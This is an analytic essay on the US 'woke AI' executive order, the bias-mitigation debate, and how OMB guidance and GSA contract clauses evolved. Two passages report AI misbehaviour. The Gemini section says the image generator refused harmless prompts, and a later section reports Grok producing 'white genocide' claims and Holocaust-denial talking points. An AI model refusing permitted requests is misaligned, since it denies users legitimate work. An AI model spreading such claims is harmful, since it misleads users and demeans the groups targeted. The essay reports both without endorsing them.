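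Claude, Gemini and Grok all did well on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which uses 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025). The prompts in each pair present the same question from opposing political perspectives, and the test measures whether the model answers both with comparable reasoning and evidence. Anthropic released the test openly so that competitors and researchers could rerun or improve it.

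This is a sensible measure of neutral procedure, but it leaves a lot out. A model could get a perfect score by writing equally good essays for and against a false claim. Pairs also allow for only two sides, which suits American party politics better than it suits libertarians, socialists or most other countries. The test doesn't measure whether answers change anybody's vote, or whether the model stereotypes women or Black people. A good score on pairs also doesn't rule out a political lean on open questions. Grok still leaned left in the Washington Post's test. According to 404 Media, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited several studies that found the company's models not "uniquely politically biased", but a model could fit that description and still be as biased as its rivals.

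### Whether bias mitigation is ideological too

Conservatives can also use the argument that neutrality is impossible. If no model is neutral, then a developer who adjusts a model to reduce social bias is promoting an ideology too, and an elected government may prefer a different one. Salvaggio comes close to granting that such a developer is promoting an ideology. He cites an analysis that found ChatGPT advised women to expect lower salaries than equally qualified men. He notes that objecting to this advice assumes we want women and men to seek the same pay for the same work.

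Critics could reply that developers should state their values openly. That would address the complaint about hidden manipulation, but it gives no reason to prefer one set of stated values to another. Gab is open about Arya's Christian and conservative values, and the 2025 order permits ideological judgments that users can easily see. Openness may also give users only limited protection, since Fisher and colleagues report that biased models influence political decisions even among users who know about the bias.

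Salvaggio relies more on accountability. He wants people to keep examining what these systems decide and to correct biases as they emerge. Outside scrutiny can catch mistakes that a developer missed. But the president who signed the order was elected, unlike OpenAI or the academics who audit it, so critics need a further reason why the government of the day should not be the judge. Fisher and colleagues give one when discussing their proposed "political nutrition label", a published breakdown of a model's leanings. They warn that if governments designed the label, a ruling party could make it show how strongly each model supports the current leader.

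Law is a firmer basis for correcting a model where it applies. Congress has barred employers from paying women less than men for equal work, so a developer who corrects the salary advice can cite that decision and not just the company's preference. But no statute settles how many of 100 imaginary chief executives should be women.

EFF's argument from accuracy works for its example of judges, because the images misrepresent the profession. It would not justify images showing equal numbers of male and female chief executives if most chief executives were men.

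The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who defends bias mitigation only by saying that nothing is neutral. It is much weaker against corrections based on law or fact. Critics have to defend the remaining adjustments case by case, as choices about what a model should do.

### How much neutrality the government demands

Defenders of the order can also argue that it never required perfect neutrality, since its rule for developers covers only judgments that are both intentional and hidden from users. The order directed OMB to account for technical limitations and give vendors latitude. On a Lawfare podcast, Alan Rozenshtein called the order's many exceptions "hugely important".

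OMB's guidance of December 2025, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), was milder still. It repeated the neutrality principle but left out the words "such as DEI". At a minimum, agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and performs, guides for users, and a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. Agencies that want more can ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts. A vendor can meet these demands without solving the problem of political neutrality, which Rawls failed to solve. Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves.

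Civil-liberties groups think the requirement is one-sided even with its exceptions. The Brennan Center (2025) argued that a policy described as neutral would make companies conform to the administration's ideology. In spring 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA) published draft contract terms that named DEI again. In joint comments that April, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), EFF, Protect Democracy Project and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) (2026) wrote that the draft left broad concepts such as "objectivity" undefined, and that ideological neutrality is "neither technically definable nor measurable", a point CDT had made in an earlier analysis. Their most serious objection was that the terms contradict themselves by requiring unbiased tools while listing disfavoured viewpoints, so no company could comply with both provisions.

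The claim that neutrality cannot be measured goes too far, since paired prompts measure one kind of it. But vendors have no agreement on whether this is the kind that matters, or on what score would be good enough. The charge of contradiction is also overstated, because a company could obey a rule against slanting answers towards any dogma, including DEI, by not slanting them at all.

Because the order counts unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI concepts, an official could treat a fair summary of research on either one as a violation. A vendor worried about its contract would have good reason to steer its model away from both topics, which would bias the model in the opposite direction. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls neutrality a worthy goal but doubts that it translates into "concrete, easily enforced public policies".

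GSA seems to have accepted some of this. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause GSA issued in the autumn drops most of the draft's references to unbiased AI principles, along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build a model that prioritises accuracy and objectivity, a standard of degree much like the one Raz had in mind. But the government may still test any model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend the model at any time. Officials will still have to decide what counts as ideological, and the clause gives vendors less text to hold them to than the order did.

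## Whether the order removes protections against discrimination

Civil-rights groups expect officials to use that discretion against bias mitigation. On the day Trump signed the 2025 order, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of The Leadership Conference called it "a license to discriminate for profit". Davis Canty (2025), who directs technology policy at the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies, a think tank concerned with Black communities, wrote in *The False Neutrality of Trump's 'Woke-Free' AI Plan* that under the administration's approach the tools for addressing bias become "a form of bias". EFF predicted that the order "would force developers to roll back efforts to reduce biases". These critics fear that once the government calls mitigation ideology, a company can drop it and call the result neutral.

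The charge could be about the order's purpose, its text or its effects, and each needs different evidence. If critics mean that the administration set out to weaken protections against discrimination, the evidence would be officials' statements and other actions. If they mean that the order requires companies to drop mitigations, readers can check the order and the contract terms that followed. EFF's version is a prediction about effects, that companies facing vague terms and the possible loss of a contract may drop mitigations to be safe, even if no rule requires it. To confirm this, critics would need to find a developer that removed a mitigation after July 2025 because of the order.

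The order doesn't repeal any civil-rights law, and an executive order can't do that. Its binding part doesn't mention tests for discrimination. It does discourage one kind of mitigation, a hidden instruction to vary the race and sex of the people in an LLM's stories, though a developer could probably keep such an instruction by disclosing it.

### Where the law requires attention to race and sex

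The National Fair Housing Alliance makes the most detailed legal argument in *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), a letter of 31 March that the Leadership Conference, the American Civil Liberties Union, Color of Change and two other groups also signed. The signatories accept that the government has a legitimate interest in keeping AI from becoming a partisan weapon. They object that GSA's draft called DEI a dogma, even though many practices called DEI are lawful and civil-rights law requires some of them.

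Their main example is disparate impact, a legal doctrine under which a rule that mentions no group can still be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court recognised the doctrine in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991.

Suppose an employer uses an LLM to screen job applications, and it passes 50 of 100 applicants from one group and 30 of 100 from another. The second group's pass rate is three-fifths of the first group's. Under a guideline that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The LLM would have had to pass 40 applicants from the second group to reach that threshold.

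The ratio alone doesn't prove discrimination, because the employer may be able to show that its criteria are necessary for the job. But perhaps the tool marks people down for gaps in their employment history, and the employer finds that such gaps don't predict job performance. The employer removes that criterion and runs the tool again. Now 42 applicants from the second group pass, and the ratio is 0.84.

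The tool didn't use anyone's group membership, but the employer needed that information to calculate the ratio. The signatories therefore argue that a system designed to ignore protected traits "is not neutral" where the law requires attention to them.

The law also limits how the employer can fix a bad ratio. Passing ten more applicants because of their race or sex would have meant treating people differently on grounds that the same statute forbids. The signatories seem to accept this limit, since they asked GSA to stop AI systems from using protected traits as inputs where civil-rights law applies, except for authorised purposes such as audits for discrimination. Their argument therefore supports testing for discrimination much more strongly than it supports adjusting results by group. It applies to decisions about jobs, housing and loans, but not to how a chatbot should discuss systemic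 racism.

The order doesn't forbid the employer's test either. An auditor can calculate a ratio without believing in unconscious bias or any other concept on the order's list. The risk is that officials will mistake the calculation for an endorsement of those concepts. The law firm Baker Botts warned that under GSA's first draft, officials might treat companies' programmes for testing demographic bias as "prohibited ideological content", even though state laws increasingly require such programmes.

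The signatories proposed replacing the neutrality rule with a requirement that contractors show that they comply with civil-rights statutes, including the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. GSA could have added that requirement and kept the neutrality rule, which would have answered much of the charge.

### Weaker enforcement elsewhere

The administration's actions outside the 2025 order give critics better evidence of its purpose. In April 2025 Trump signed a separate order telling federal agencies to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The administration argued that the doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforces by race to avoid lawsuits. The statutes remain in force, and workers can still sue, but a rejected applicant seldom knows how a screening tool scored other applicants. An employer that doesn't expect a federal investigation also has less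 reason to test its tools.

In December 2025 Trump signed another order, this one against state AI laws. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and seven other civil-rights organisations explained in a joint statement that the order directs agencies to review and challenge such laws, singles out those on algorithmic discrimination, and threatens states' broadband funding. The committee's president, Damon Hewitt, called it "a virtual invitation to discrimination". The coalition also pointed out that the president can't override state law without Congress, and that the Senate had voted 99–1 earlier that year to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a bill. The order can therefore make it costly for states to keep their laws, but it doesn't strike them down.

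The administration released its AI Action Plan on the same day as the 2025 order. Davis Canty reports that the plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove mentions of misinformation, climate and DEI from its AI Risk Management Framework, a widely used guide for organisations that build or use AI. The Leadership Conference overstated the effect when it described this part of the plan as removing "any federal safeguards" against discrimination. The framework is voluntary, and one of its main references to diversity and inclusion concerns who works on AI risk. Its advice on managing harmful bias is separate, so NIST could follow the instruction without changing that advice.

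It is unclear whether NIST has rewritten the framework. GSA's draft of March 2026 still asked vendors for documentation consistent with it.

Given these measures, the administration plausibly wants less enforcement against unintentional discrimination. The measures also suggest that critics put too much of the blame on the "woke AI" order. An employer deciding whether to test a hiring tool has more reason to care about the April order, which directly addresses disparate impact, than about rules for chatbots the government buys.

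### When mitigation made the pictures false

Google's Gemini image generator is the hardest case for the critics. In February 2024, it drew racially diverse Founding Fathers, Vikings, popes and German soldiers of the Second World War. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then the senior vice president in charge of the product, said Google had tuned it to show a range of people because someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see only one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had also become far too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

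The administration says the images came from putting DEI ahead of accuracy, while Salvaggio blames poor testing. Google's explanation supports part of each account. The company deliberately made its pictures more diverse, but it evidently didn't intend to falsify history, since it withdrew the feature within weeks.

Gemini's images show that EFF's argument from accuracy doesn't hold for every mitigation. A rule against such images also wouldn't remove any protection, because no civil-rights law entitles people to an inaccurate picture of the Founding Fathers. But the case has very little bearing on the employer's screening tool. Gemini's developers changed what the system produced without checking where the change made sense, whereas the employer measured a result and removed a criterion that didn't work.

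The order's binding part covers LLMs, so it doesn't clearly cover the image generator that did most to inspire it. In his December 2025 guidance, Vought asks agencies to take the same approach to documentation for image generators only "where practicable".

### From the budget office to the contracts

That guidance, M-26-04, contains no instruction for vendors to drop mitigations. Agencies can ask vendors for the results of bias tests. They can also ask for details of how a vendor guards against biased output through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad answers. The memo doesn't define "bias". Its one example of a bias test concerns political topics, but a test for racial stereotypes would also fit the wording.

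Other parts of M-26-04 could make a vendor nervous. Agencies may ask a vendor which outputs its safety filters restrict and whether it modified the model to comply with foreign regulation. GSA's March draft required a similar disclosure about foreign rules. The National Fair Housing Alliance and its co-signatories warned that companies might remove features that protect civil rights, such as those the European Union's AI Act requires, to avoid reporting them. M-26-04 also directs agencies to identify the relevant contract terms as material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

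GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, went further than the order. It would have banned contractors from intentionally encoding ideological judgments, without the order's exception for judgments that the user requests or can readily see, so a vendor could no longer have protected itself by disclosing an instruction about race or gender. Under the draft, an AI system also "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A vendor with a rule against profiling people by ethnicity might have had to set it aside for government users.

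The draft came closer than any other published version to requiring vendors to remove a safeguard. CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC warned that it would have the effect of "forcing vendors to remove even more safeguards" and driving responsible companies away. But GSA added a sentence exempting vendors from retraining their models to comply with the rule on refusals. In its letter, the National Fair Housing Alliance applies this sentence to the neutrality rule too and concludes that nobody could enforce that rule. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the sentence appears only in the passage on refusals.

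GSA published a second draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that this draft gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination. GSA also removed the provision requiring systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", according to EPIC (2026). Critics therefore had to rely mainly on the vagueness of the remaining terms.

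In comments of 3 August, EPIC, CDT, EFF and the advocacy group Upturn objected that GSA wanted to use its own benchmarks to judge compliance with principles it hadn't defined. Officials could then decide whether a model passed, and a developer might change its model to suit the administration of the day. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, had made a similar complaint in July. It called the government's way of applying the principles infeasible and asked for widely available tests in place of undisclosed ones. Software companies have a commercial interest in lighter terms, but the civil-liberties groups identified the same problem.

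GSA's final clause, which drops most references to the principles, took effect on 19 October. Will reports that it requires contractors to tell the government within seven calendar days about any material change that materially increases output bias or weakens safety guardrails. This counts against the critics' charge, because a vendor that dropped a mitigation would have to report the change if it made the model much more biased.

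The value of that provision depends on what "bias" covers. In GSA's March draft, a list of known biases that vendors had to document mentioned commercial, political and personal considerations, but not race or sex. The civil-rights groups had asked GSA to state that bias includes unlawful discrimination. Without such a statement, an official could treat the notice as a requirement to report only political slant.

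The new clause also caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of an order if the government terminates that order for cause. Will (2026), in *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, quotes CDT's Quinn Anex-Ries, who expects "significantly fewer harmful effects" from the scaled-back version. The clause no longer lists the principles, but contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to them on request. Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, welcomed government tests for bias but worried that "ideological" could become a code word for content that officials dislike.

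The principles remain in force elsewhere in the government. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon told military acquisition leaders in a memo of 20 October, one day after GSA's clause took effect, that compliance with the order and M-26-04 is mandatory. The Pentagon attached templates for choosing which documents to demand, soliciting bids and writing contracts, and allowed its departments to adapt the wording to each purchase. A company that sells the same model through GSA and to the Pentagon may therefore face two different sets of terms.

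### Whether any developer has removed a mitigation

There is no documented case of a developer removing a mitigation because of the order. Meta's work to reduce what it saw as a left-wing bias in Llama 4 came three months before the order, so it isn't an example. xAI's model cards for Grok, which describe the model and its risks, provide a weak hint of such a removal. Hickok notes that the card for Grok 4 acknowledged political bias, while the updated card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". This shows only that xAI disclosed less, and Hickok doesn't attribute the change to the order.

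Vendors had seen little enforcement to react to. Hickok's organisation and others complained to OMB that Grok had produced claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa and talking points from Holocaust denial. By March 2026 the government had taken no action under the order and was expanding its use of Grok, including on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users. This supports the suspicion that the administration cares mainly about bias from the left. It also weakens EFF's prediction, because companies have less reason to make their models worse when no one has been penalised.

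Vendors had more reason to fear the government's buying power in general. In early 2026, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude during a dispute over its possible use for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. CDT and the other groups cite a report that nearly a dozen agencies quickly complied. The dispute wasn't about DEI, but it showed other vendors that they could lose federal business if they restricted how the government uses a model.

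Under the first contracts, OpenAI charged $1 and xAI $0.42 per agency, according to Hickok. Any pressure must therefore come mostly from the hope of larger sales later or the wish to stay on good terms with the administration. Companies also have alternatives to changing their models. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that some companies warned in August that they might seek government contracts outside GSA.

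A developer could also weaken a mitigation only in the version it sells to the government. Hickok points out that the public can't see what these versions contain or how they perform in official tests. GSA's March draft also allowed the government to keep secret the benchmarks that might prompt such a change.
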